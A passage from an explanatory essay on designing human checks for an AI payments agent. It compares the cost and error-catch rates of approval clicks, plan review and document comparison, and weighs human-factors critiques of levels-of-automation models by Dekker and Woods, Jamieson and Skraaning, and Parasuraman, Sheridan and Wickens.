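| Clicking to approve | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | £0.30 | £8,300 | £8,900 |
| Comparing documents | 80% | 40% | 10% | 0% | £1.50 | £9,850 | £5,650 |

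Plan review catches 60% of the errors in the first version and 18% in the second, where it costs more than doing nothing. The reviewers are equally careful in both versions, but most of the plans in the second look sensible because the missing document isn't mentioned in them.

Adding a click to the document comparison would reduce the second total from £5,650 to about £4,560, if the two checks catch errors independently. Almost all the benefit comes from catching action errors, where the amount in the tool call differs from the amount the agent had decided on. Software could compare those two amounts at almost no cost, so the clerk wouldn't need to.

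Investigators often disagree about stage labels, so it helps to work out how many would have to be wrong to change the choice. In the second version, plan review would become cheaper than comparing documents only if at least 7 of the 13 perception errors were really decision errors. Comparing documents would remain cheaper even if 11 of the 13 were really analysis errors. The line between perception and analysis is the hardest to judge from a trace, but it has little effect on this choice, though it could have more with different detection rates.

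Twenty errors are also a small sample, and the mix of errors will change as the company fixes the agent. If a new mail tool reads scans correctly, most of the perception errors may disappear, and people may no longer need to compare documents on every payment.

### The objection from interdependence

The calculation treats oversight as assigning tasks, which some human factors researchers think is the wrong way to design work with machines. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticised methods that divide work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argued that automation, besides replacing a person in one part of a job, changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

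Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich developed this into an argument about interdependence. Even when a machine does a task by itself, people may need to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. The machine may also need something from them. A list of who does what leaves out these needs, which often determine whether the arrangement works.

The cost table wrongly gives clicking to approve a fixed 0% chance of catching perception errors. If the approval screen also showed the supplier's documents, the clerk might catch most of them. The clerk's success at the decision stage depends on what the agent passes on from the perception stage, and a profile with four separate settings doesn't record that.

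Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines told their pilots to think of cockpit automation as a simple series of levels, then dropped the idea because pilots switch features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle on and off independently. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

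The airlines' experience is mainly evidence against using a single scale, since a stage profile allows for different combinations. But Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this answer, and warn that using several scales, such as one per stage, may only describe each particular system instead of giving designers useful general predictions. That would be a serious failing in a scientific theory. It matters less to a company placing checks on one agent, because the company can measure its own error and detection rates, though it can't look them up in a table.

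In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Woods, and to a later paper by Dekker and Hollnagel. They said their critics had caricatured the 2000 model and made factual and conceptual errors in describing it. They also defended situation awareness, workload and trust, which the critics had called "folk models" without a strong scientific basis. In their view, researchers can distinguish all three from performance and measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings.

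The reply is right that the 2000 model is more than a list of who does what, since its procedure puts the effects on people first. Designers can also measure those effects, which answers part of the objection, because they can check whether a new arrangement has left people less aware of what is happening. But measuring a clerk's situation awareness doesn't show what information the clerk is missing or how to supply it.

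Wickens's later work partly closes that gap. In 2017, Wickens suggested both simplifying and elaborating the degree-of-automation trade-off to make it more useful in design. According to slides published by NASA, transparency can reduce the greater problems that a high degree of automation causes when it fails, while keeping its benefits. This is close to what Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich mean by letting people see what a machine is doing. But they also demand that people be able to redirect the machine, which transparency alone doesn't make possible. A clerk who can see a mistake but can only approve or reject the whole payment has limited use for the extra information.

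A designer can add two columns to the profile, one for what the person needs from the agent at each stage and one for what the agent needs from the person. The clerk needs a list of the documents the agent couldn't read, and a way to correct the amount as well as reject it. The agent needs any information that never reaches the mailbox. If a supplier phones the clerk to say that the invoice is wrong, the original profile doesn't make anyone responsible for passing that on to the agent.
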